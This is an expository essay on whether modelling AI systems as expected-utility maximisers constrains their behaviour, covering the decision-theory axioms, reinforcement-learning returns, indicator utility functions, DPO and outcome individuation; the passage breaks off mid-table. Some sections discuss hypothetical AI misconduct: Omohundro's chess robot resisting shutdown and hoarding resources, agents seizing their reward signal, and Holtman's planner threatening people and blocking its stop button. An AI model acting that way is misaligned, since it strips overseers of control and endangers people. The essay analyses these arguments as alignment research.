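# The rational-agent assumption in AI alignment: notation or a restriction on behaviour

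## What alignment researchers mean by a rational agent

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Many of its arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers need a way to reason about a machine without seeing its code. They usually borrow one from economics and treat the machine as a rational agent, which means it ranks possible outcomes consistently and picks the action that does best on average by that ranking. Economists write the ranking as a utility function and call such an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

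Critics object that any behaviour can be described as that of a rational agent, given odd enough preferences, so the description has no predictive value. Whether they are right depends on definitions that informal discussions often omit. Some of these definitions come from decision theory and others from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. The two sets of definitions are less compatible than their shared vocabulary suggests.

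### Agents, histories and policies

The agent is the part that chooses, and the environment is everything it acts on. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, places the boundary between them at the limit of the agent's absolute control. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as part of the environment, even though they are physically part of the robot.

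At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which may reveal only part of what is going on. In the self-driving car example from *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), driving down a street is an action, and a view of Bud's Diner on the right is an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given time. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, after every history, including histories that never occur.

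The environment has a corresponding rule, which gives the probability of each next observation given the history and the latest action. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by the environment's, step by step, gives the probability of every possible history. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution over histories from those the environment allows.

### Lotteries and expected utility

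An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns numbers to, such as a sum of money, the state of the world next Tuesday, or a whole history. This definition is deliberately loose, and much of the later argument depends on that. An agent can seldom choose an outcome directly, so it chooses a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

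*Preferences and Utility*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on AI, describes a cautious agent whose utility for money runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for a million dollars, with half a million at about 0.73. Suppose this agent can have either half a million for certain or a 70% chance of a million and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $700,000 on average, but its expected utility is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70. This is less than 0.73, so the agent takes the half million. If the chance of winning were 75%, the agent would gamble. The 0.73 means that the agent is indifferent between half a million dollars and a 73% chance of a million, and is not a measure of satisfaction.

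### The four axioms and what they yield

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences over lotteries take this numerical form exactly when they meet four conditions.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging them equally good, which differs from having no view on how they compare. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with one person who is equally happy with an apple or a banana and another who cannot compare justice and mercy. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

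Independence requires that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers the first when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble with even a tiny chance of it.

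The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. Results of this type are called representation theorems. Poole and Mackworth start from a slightly longer list of axioms and give a proof that also constructs the utilities. They assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble produces one large gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the overall probability of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

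The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves every preference unchanged. For example, multiplying the cautious agent's utilities by 10 and adding 5 turns the comparison of 0.73 with 0.70 into one of 12.3 with 12.0. Utility is like temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zero points and degree sizes. It makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another on such a scale.

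These axioms rule out some combinations of choices once the outcomes are fixed in advance. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people who take the certain million also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two problems differ only in an 89% chance that pays $1 million under both options in the first problem and nothing under both in the second, so this pair of choices violates independence, and no utility function on sums of money fits both.

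The axioms do not restrict what an agent wants. The preferences come first, and the utility function summarises them. In Poole and Mackworth's words, "Rationality does not impose any conditions on what the utility function looks like." They give the example of Chris, who has $29 and badly wants a $30 toy. Chris would gladly stake $9 to win $1 on a fair coin toss, because the last dollar buys the toy. The bet loses $4 on average, but taking it is rational in the theorem's sense. The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, which does not imply that the agent contains a utility function or calculates with one.

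### Reward, return and utility

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions available in each. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward from the environment. The probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend only on the current state and action.

Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

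The return is the total reward from some moment onward. Researchers often apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward one step ahead by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. If rewards are bounded, discounting keeps the sum finite even when it has infinitely many terms. Suppose the robot picks up two cans, then one, then runs flat and has to be rescued, for rewards of 2, 1 and −3. The undiscounted return is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. With γ = 0.9 it is 2 + 0.9 − 2.43 = 0.47, which is higher because the penalty for the rescue comes last and is discounted most.

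A return is thus a utility function on histories that adds up step by step. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. A utility function doesn't require an external signal. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. It therefore leaves out agents that care about anything other than an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI to use a utility function on whole histories, with discounted reward as a special case.

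The conversion also works in the other direction. Bowling and colleagues note that any utility function on histories can be split into rewards by setting each reward equal to the change in utility from the latest step. Computing such a reward can require the entire history, and a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state or latest step, cannot express every preference.

An agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its effective utility function, especially in conditions unlike those of its training, as Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety*. This weakens the case that *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes for modelling agents built on language models as utility maximisers. The paper argues that the model often fits these agents better than it fits people, because developers explicitly train and deploy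 them to optimise objectives.

### The model at work in alignment

An early and influential use is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008. Its thesis is that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless something explicitly counteracts them. The steps of the argument are easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version. A system that can rewrite its own code gains from every lasting improvement, but a careless rewrite could corrupt its goals, so it has reason to make those goals explicit. When goals conflict, such as playing chess and playing checkers, a utility function determines the trade-off.

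Omohundro then uses a strong form of the expected utility theorem, which says that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all of its weaknesses and, in the limit, behave as a "rational economic agent". Omohundro derives the drives from this. A chess robot would resist being switched off because it could then win no more games. It would protect its utility function because it might stop playing chess if its goals were altered, and it would seek more resources because they would let it play more chess.

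This goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows what follows if preferences satisfy the axioms. The claim that a capable system's preferences will satisfy them is a separate thesis, the coherence argument. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique posted on LessWrong, identifies the step to a utility function as a key assumption of Omohundro's. The drives also require a utility function that counts chess games won out in the world. As Omohundro's own discussion shows, if the function instead measured the number stored in an internal register that records wins, the robot would do best by raising that number directly and would have no need to play chess.

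Hibbard puts the rational agent into equations, so that one can study its possible harmful behaviour before anybody builds it. Outcomes are histories, because a history is all the information the agent has about how things turned out. Write h for a history, ha for that history followed by action a, and hao for the same followed by observation o. The agent has a utility function u, a discount factor γ and a model ρ of how likely each observation is. Its policy π comes from three lines:

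v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

π(h) = the action a with the highest v(ha)

The first line defines the value of a history as its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages over the environment's possible responses. Applying them alternately searches the tree of possible futures, much as a chess player considers moves and replies, and the last line selects the action with the highest value. Because u accrues at every step, the utility the agent uses to compare lotteries is the discounted total v.

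Hibbard gives the example of a police robot watching a gunman aim at a victim. Hibbard assigns nine outcomes values between 0 and 1 and gives each action a set of probabilities over them. Shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. That choice depends on the assigned values and probabilities, since the method of calculation favours neither action. Hibbard adds that utility functions can also express rule-based ethics by scoring each history for the number and severity of the rules the agent breaks. This flexibility helps designers specify almost any behaviour, but it makes prediction harder, because the same equations fit an agent that keeps its promises whatever the consequences and one that breaks them whenever it would benefit.

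Researchers still use the model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, although no computer could run it exactly. In Levine's summary of the general view, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over complete courses of events. Levine gives two reasons to expect this of AI systems: competition may weed out agents with exploitable inconsistencies, and reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly. The serious drawback, according to Levine, is that the view assumes unlimited computing power, since no real machine could update exactly or search through exponentially many futures.

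### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a system's behaviour can be written as maximising some utility function is weaker than the claim that writing it this way rules out behaviour we might otherwise have expected. Omohundro's conclusions require the stronger claim.

Omohundro's argument implies that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being switched off unless its designers had taken special care. But if outcomes can be whole histories, a robot that stops the moment somebody reaches for the switch also maximises a utility function. One example is an indicator utility function, which assigns 1 to doing what the robot's policy does and 0 to anything else. A robot that resists being switched off maximises a different function. Watching either robot therefore can't refute the claim that it maximises some utility function, and predicting resistance requires a premise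 about which function the robot has.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, state a premise of this sort openly. In their model, reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. If two policies lead to the same probabilities over outcomes, the agent has no reason to favour the more scrupulous one. They also assume, among other conditions, that the agent knows its environment and that the designer can convey only limited information about what people want. From these assumptions they prove that a highly capable agent does worse by the designer's true preferences than the best policy chosen in complete ignorance. Each of these assumptions could be false of a given system.

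## Why any fixed behaviour maximises some utility function

The construction behind the indicator utility function fits on one line. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah set it out in 2018 to argue that theorems about rational choice cannot, on their own, show that a highly capable AI will pursue goals. Take any policy that names one action after every history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

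The agent collects U at every step, and the utility of a whole history is the total.

Suppose first that an episode lasts N steps whatever the agent does. Each step adds at most 1 to the total, so no policy can total more than N. The policy used to define U scores 1 at every step, whatever the environment does, so it always totals N and is optimal. Any policy with some chance of acting differently after a history it can reach scores 0 when it does so and at most 1 at every other step, so its expected total is below N. If the steps never end, a discount factor keeps the totals finite and the same argument applies. With γ = 0.9, for example, the maximum total is 10, and a single departure always brings the total below that.

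The second half of the proof matters because a function that assigns 0 to everything already makes every policy optimal. The indicator function, by contrast, makes one chosen policy better than all others.

The proof holds however the environment works and whatever the agent believes about it. If we put U into Hibbard's equations, the action with the highest value is always the one the policy specifies, even when the model ρ of the environment is badly wrong. The agent's preferences also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because U assigns a number to every history and the agent ranks lotteries over histories by their average U.

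### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its motors follow a long stored list of random numbers and it ignores its sensors. Its indicator function assigns 1 to each twitch on the list at the scheduled moment and 0 to any other movement, so the robot always gets the maximum score. If it falls off a table and breaks at step 500, we can count the breakdown as part of its behaviour and assign 1 to lying still from step 501 onwards.

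A second robot maximises the number of twitches it makes over its lifetime. When nothing disturbs them, the two robots might move in exactly the same way. But the second, like Omohundro's chess robot, has a reason to gather resources and stop anybody from unplugging it. The first has no such reason, although it also maximises a utility function.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe. Each one perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The reply then discusses when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, which involves simplicity and predictive success.

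Few people expect advanced AI to resemble the twitching robot. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), argues that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and that becoming more consistent will rarely turn them into twitching robots. This may well be right, but it is a claim about which utility functions real systems are likely to have, and the construction is not evidence for or against it.

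### When the episode can end early

The simple version of the proof assumed that the agent cannot change the number of steps. Without that assumption it can fail.

Suppose an episode lasts three steps unless the agent ends it sooner, and the policy is to end the episode at the first step and wait at any later step. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 before the episode ends. An agent that ignores the policy once and obeys it afterwards earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Discounting removes this advantage only if γ is below about 0.62. With γ = 0.9, the disobedient agent still earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

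This failure is awkward because critics often use an indicator function to describe agents such as a robot that switches itself off, and the simple version would reward that robot for staying on.

The usual fix rewards an action only if the whole history has matched the policy. Define U(h, a) as 1 if a and every earlier action in h are what the policy would have done at that point, and as 0 otherwise. Ending the episode at once still gives a total of 1, but the disobedient agent now gets 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.

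The general proof compares the policy with any alternative. Until the alternative first chooses a different action, both face the same histories with the same probabilities, so they receive the same reward. From that step on, the alternative receives nothing, while the policy receives at least the reward of 1 for that step. An alternative with any chance of deviating therefore does strictly worse on average, regardless of episode length.

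The repair has a small drawback. After one departure from the policy, every continuation gets 0, so the function no longer singles out what the policy would do next, although a policy is supposed to cover those histories too. Giving 0 for each compliant action and −1 for each departure avoids this. An agent that always follows the policy totals 0, any departure brings the total below 0, and each further departure lowers it again. This is the original function with 1 subtracted at every step, which changes how episodes of different lengths compare.

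### Earlier versions of the idea

Shah did not present the construction as new, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the observation before. Shah linked to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). One of its authors replied that the simple version can give an agent a reason to avoid ending the episode.

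The paper proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise the model's rewards. Leike and colleagues used the idea to argue that a correct reward function could in principle remove a whole class of problems, including agents that resist being switched off and agents that cheat when nobody is watching. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids these problems. Suppose the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, they argue, any optimal policy for this reward will produce behaviour from H with probability 1. The argument also needs there to be a policy that can keep the history in H whatever the environment does, because if staying in H depends on luck, even an optimal policy may fail to do so.

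They call the reward function a trivial example, then ask whether the reward model can represent such a function, whether it can learn the function from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the trained agent's behaviour will come close enough to H. The existence proof does not help answer these questions, because whoever writes down H has already solved the hard part of the problem.

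Daniel Dewey had given a version of the proof seven years earlier, in a longer draft of *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011). Welch and Tyler (2011) argued about the draft online that April, and the paper came out in August in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. A later version left the proof out.

Dewey had argued that highly intelligent agents that maximise a reward signal from their environment share a pattern of bad behaviour, since they have reason to take control of the signal. Dewey showed that there can't be a matching result for agents that apply their own utility function to histories, because every agent can be described as one of these. Any agent A maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The condition covers the whole history, so Dewey's version never had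 the problem with early endings.

This construction requires the agent to apply the utility function itself. If the reward instead comes from outside the agent, the environment determines its value, and writing down a definition does not make the environment send 1s.

Some early readers thought the construction was a cheat, because the only way to learn which action scores 1 is to run A, and once A has produced its action, the label adds nothing. They compared it to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The reply was that a machine built this way does choose the action with the highest utility, so it meets the definition. That is correct, but the readers' objection was that the construction isn't useful, and critics of the rational-agent assumption would agree with them.

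### Random behaviour

So far, each policy has assigned a single action to each history. The robot could instead toss a fair coin at each step to decide whether to twitch left or right.

Let V(L) and V(R) be the highest expected totals available after twitching left and after twitching right. A robot that goes left with probability p, and does as well as possible afterwards, expects

p · V(L) + (1 − p) · V(R).

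The robot's expected utility is a straight-line function of p. If V(L) is larger, the robot does best by always going left, and if V(R) is larger, by always going right. A coin toss is optimal only when the two are equal, and then the line is flat, so every other value of p is just as good. A coin-flipping policy can therefore be optimal for some utility function, but never the only optimal policy.

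If a robot flips a coin to choose between twitching left and twitching right, a utility function that assigns 1 to either twitch and 0 to everything else makes its behaviour optimal. The same function fits a robot that twitches left 80% of the time and one that always twitches left. It specifies which actions the robot might take, but not how often it takes them.

There are limited ways to avoid this. Most computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, and if we include that value in the description, the policy is deterministic and the ordinary construction works. Or we can wait until the robot has finished, write down what it did and assign 1 to exactly that. But a function made this way describes a single run and will almost certainly fail if the robot runs again.

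### Rewards with a penalty for change

One common way of training language models does single out random policies, because its objective contains something besides reward. Developers start from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. They then reward good answers while penalising the new policy for moving away from the reference. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π for the new policy and π_ref for the reference. Training aims to maximise the average, over the answers that π gives, of

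r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive when they differ.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their training method on the exact solution to this problem, which earlier work had already derived:

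π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. If we call this policy π*, the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to go from a policy to a reward. Any policy π that gives every answer some probability is the unique optimum when the reward is β · log(π/π_ref). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this link between rewards and optimal policies as the key idea of the method.

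Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. Rewards of log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 for the first answer and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 for the second then make giving the first answer 80% of the time the only optimal policy.

| Probability of first answer | Average reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
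| 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 0.69 | −0.22 |

Without the penalty, the policy that always gives the first answer would win with 0.47. With it, the 80/20 policy beats every alternative.

This is consistent with the result about coin-flippers, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the objective is no longer an average of numbers attached to outcomes. The objective also violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two options can't be better than both. Here the 80/20 mixture is better than either answer given with certainty.

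For the identity to hold, Rafailov and colleagues require β to be positive and the reference policy to give every answer some probability. The reward is then unique except for an amount that depends only on the prompt. A policy that never gives a particular answer would need a reward of minus infinity for that answer, so the identity covers deterministic policies, the easy case for the indicator function, only as a limit.

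The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. If the reference already splits 80/20 between the two answers, the same policy has a reward of 0 for both. These numbers measure how the model differs from the reference, so they shouldn't be read as what the model values.

The method gets its empirical content from data on people's preferences. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards, as given by the standard Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) cancels out of that difference, so developers can train the policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In the example the difference is about 1.39, which implies that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the same policy implies only about 53%. People's actual choices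 could refute either figure, but not the identity, which holds for any policy with positive probabilities.

### An agent with safety interlocks

The indicator function has also served as a counterexample in an argument about safety design. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with three interlocks, mechanisms that stop it under certain conditions. One is an emergency stop button and another is a time limit. The third stops the agent when the expected utility of its plans, which Holtman treats as a measure of the agent's power, rises above a set level. Once any interlock triggers, the agent performs a null action at every later step.

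The agent plans with a model of the world that leaves out the interlocks, then carries out the chosen action in the real world, where they exist. In the model, pressing the stop button does not affect the agent's ability to act, so the planner has no direct reason to use resources to keep people away from the button.

Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent, economically rational agent with reward function R will develop an incentive to remove the interlocks, because they hinder it from maximising R over the long run. Holtman replies that this confuses the real-world agent with the planner inside the model, and only the planner has the reward function R. Anyone who insists on treating the real-world agent as a rational economic actor can give it a different reward, which is 1 when it does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, stopping when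 somebody presses the button is rational because the policy prescribes it.

Holtman uses the simple version of the construction without the repair. This causes no problem here because a stopped agent keeps performing null actions, so stopping does not shorten the episode.

The reply shows that a rational agent won't necessarily remove its interlocks. It isn't evidence that the agent is safe, and Holtman doesn't use it that way. The case for safety rests on the planning model, and Holtman describes several ways it could fail. For example, a planner rewarded for making paperclips might find that it can get people to help by threatening them, and that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. The agent would then try the same thing in the real world. If it acted before its overseers did and before the third interlock triggered, it would be dangerous. It would still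 receive the maximum indicator reward, because its policy prescribed blocking the button.

### What the construction takes for granted

Each version of the argument starts with a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible history. With two actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are about 10²⁶ histories of twenty steps. A short program may generate the actions, but then the indicator function is equally short, because it only has to run the program and check whether the action matches. The function contains no information about behaviour that was not already in the policy.

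In practice, people have only a record of what a system has done so far. Suppose somebody has watched the twitching robot choose left or right ten times and wants to predict the next five twitches. Each of the 32 possible sequences belongs to some policy that fits the first ten twitches, and each of those policies maximises its own indicator function. Saying that the robot maximises utility therefore rules out none of the 32. Any prediction requires an extra assumption, such as a preference for simple utility functions or a rule that utility depends only on the state of the world and not on the history that led to it.

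## How the description of outcomes decides whether the axioms forbid anything

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It starts with an apple and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again and three fewer pennies, and it is willing to repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

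If outcomes are fruits, these preferences break transitivity. No utility function fits them, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana than the cherry, and the cherry than the apple.

Now let outcomes be whole trading histories. There are four points at which the agent could have stopped:

| History | Fruit at the end | Pennies paid | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the apple | Apple | 0 | 0 |
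| Apple, cherry | Cherry | 1 | 1 |
| Apple, cherry, banana | Banana | 2 | 2 |
| Apple, cherry, banana, apple | Apple | 3 | 3 |

Each trade takes the agent to a history it ranks higher. The ranking never loops, because an apple the agent never traded and an apple it got back after three trades are now different outcomes. The ranking is transitive, so the agent prefers getting the apple back with three fewer pennies to never having traded.

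Both descriptions cover the same trades and differ only in which things receive a number. The online essay *a confusion about preference orderings* describes this change using diagrams with an arrow from each state to any state the agent prefers to it. These diagrams leave out preferences about the route to a state. Including those preferences requires a larger set of states, such as "in A after taking this path".

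Wiping the agent's memory before every offer would not restore the contradiction. The agent would have no trading history to care about, but we could still count an apple chosen over a banana and an apple chosen over a cherry as different outcomes.

### Asking about choices nobody can face

Fine individuation means counting two options as different because of their timing, their context or the alternatives the agent turned down. In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) asks whether decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and hopes that it can. He considers the advice to maximise expected utility misleading, because an agent that violates the axioms has no utility function to maximise and one that obeys them is already maximising expected utility. On this view, all the guidance is in the axioms, so decision theory would offer none if fine individuation made them trivial.

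Suppose somebody picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. Monday's Y was offered at a different time from Tuesday's, and against a different alternative, so the two could be described as different outcomes. Dreier worries that if outcomes can always be distinguished in this way, no series of choices could ever reveal an intransitive preference.

The usual test case is Maurice, whom the philosopher John Broome invented. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. If we split "home" into two outcomes, his ranking has no cycle:

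home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

To solve this, Dreier points out that if the ranking is transitive, Maurice must prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because whenever he could go mountaineering, staying home would be cowardly. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical and argues that we can still ask Maurice about it. If staying home involved no cowardice, would he prefer it to mountaineering? If he says yes, his preferences are transitive. If he says no, or simply hadn't noticed the cycle and doesn't care which option he turned down, they are intransitive.

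The same test works for the fruit agent. Its ranking is transitive only if it prefers an apple obtained by refusing a banana to an apple obtained by refusing a cherry. If it doesn't care about the difference, its preferences are cyclic. An agent can therefore violate the axioms, but an observer can't tell whether it has from a log of its trades alone. The observer also needs testimony or some knowledge of how the agent works.

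Preferences over impossible choices are already part of Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which requires the agent to rank acts that give the same outcome in every state of the world, even when no such act is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that results in a "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test can check the wrong preference. Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Rome should therefore be split in her case, and if we asked about two kinds of home instead, we would wrongly judge her irrational. Dreier could reply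 that we should test every such preference. Mamou accepts that this might work but thinks it requires too much of the agent, especially when there are many options.

A more damaging objection is that a sufficiently odd agent can pass Dreier's test. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an imaginary investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. If asked, he sincerely reports every non-practical preference the test requires. His preferences then count as rational, although they look as circular as before. The test therefore rules out only distinctions that the agent doesn't care about.

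### Which differences may count

Broome's answer is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, and cowardice makes staying at home worse, Maurice may count staying at home after turning them down as a separate outcome. Herb presumably may not distinguish Fiat shares by which alternative he rejected, because the rejected alternative does not affect the return.

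This brings in a substantive theory of value, as Broome intends. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, begins with the view, associated with David Hume, that no single preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference are irrational. Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, transitivity doesn't limit what a person may choose. If only some differences do, reason sometimes requires indifference, for example between a Fiat share chosen over a Renault share and the same share chosen over a Volkswagen share. A Humean can't accept that requirement, because it makes a single preference irrational.

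The rule is also hard to apply. In a variation that Filipović describes, Maurice expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that ought to matter to him, which is what the rule was supposed to settle. If feeling silly does count as a justifier, it's unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't.

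In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) report Dreier's objection to this approach, which is that a good reason for an unusual preference does not show that the agent is rational if it acted for some other reason. Baccelli and Mongin prefer a rule based on Dreier's view, under which outcomes differ if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them, though they admit that such a preference is often hard to establish.

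The rule based on actual preferences is the relevant one for predicting what an AI system will do, because the prediction depends on which differences affect the system's choices, whether or not they ought to. The twitching robot, whose utility depends on a stored list of random numbers, might be irrational under Broome's principle, but that would not change its behaviour.

Fine distinctions between outcomes also weaken the money-pump argument, which is the main argument for the axioms. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. Somebody then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. His preferences were transitive throughout, because staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from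 staying at home without that offer. Broome replies that the last offer took away what Maurice had paid for, a stay at home without cowardice, so it was like stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knew nothing that Maurice did not, and that obeying the axioms was supposed to protect him from such trades. Filipović is right that the money-pump argument works only when outcomes are things that people can exchange. This does not settle whether training would stop an AI system from making losing trades.

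### Cake, tea and menus

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen published two cases that test the contraction property, a condition more basic than transitivity. An agent that picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. Anyone who compares options in pairs and takes the best has to satisfy this condition.

In one of Sen's cases, a guest chooses first from a plate of cake. The guest takes the medium piece when there is a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when there are only the small and medium ones. This violates the contraction property if the outcomes are pieces of cake, but the guest is just politely leaving the largest piece for somebody else.

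The usual repair is to include what is left for others in the description of each outcome. No option on the two-piece plate then appears on the three-piece plate, so the contraction property holds vacuously. Broome would probably allow this repair, since politeness is a respectable reason. Dreier would ask whether politeness was this guest's reason.

We could also label the pieces by rank, as "largest", "second largest" and "smallest of three". The property still forbids some choices under these labels, although Baccelli and Mongin treat them as another way of making it vacuous. The two-piece plate now offers the largest and the second largest, and both labels also appear on the three-piece plate. The polite guest, who violated the property when the outcomes were pieces of cake, now satisfies it by taking the second largest each time. But a guest who takes the medium piece from both plates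 now violates the property, having satisfied it under the earlier description.

In Sen's other case, somebody accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser could make the same choices without any change to how we describe the outcomes. The longer menu gives the guest information about the host, which changes the guest's probabilities for what will happen at tea.

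### Allais with regret in the outcomes

People who make the choices that Maurice Allais described take a certain $1 million over a gamble, but prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. To write regret into the outcomes, imagine an urn of 100 numbered balls:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble offered against it | $2.5m | Nothing, with regret | $1m |
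| 11% chance | $1m | $1m | Nothing |
| 10% chance | $2.5m | Nothing | Nothing |

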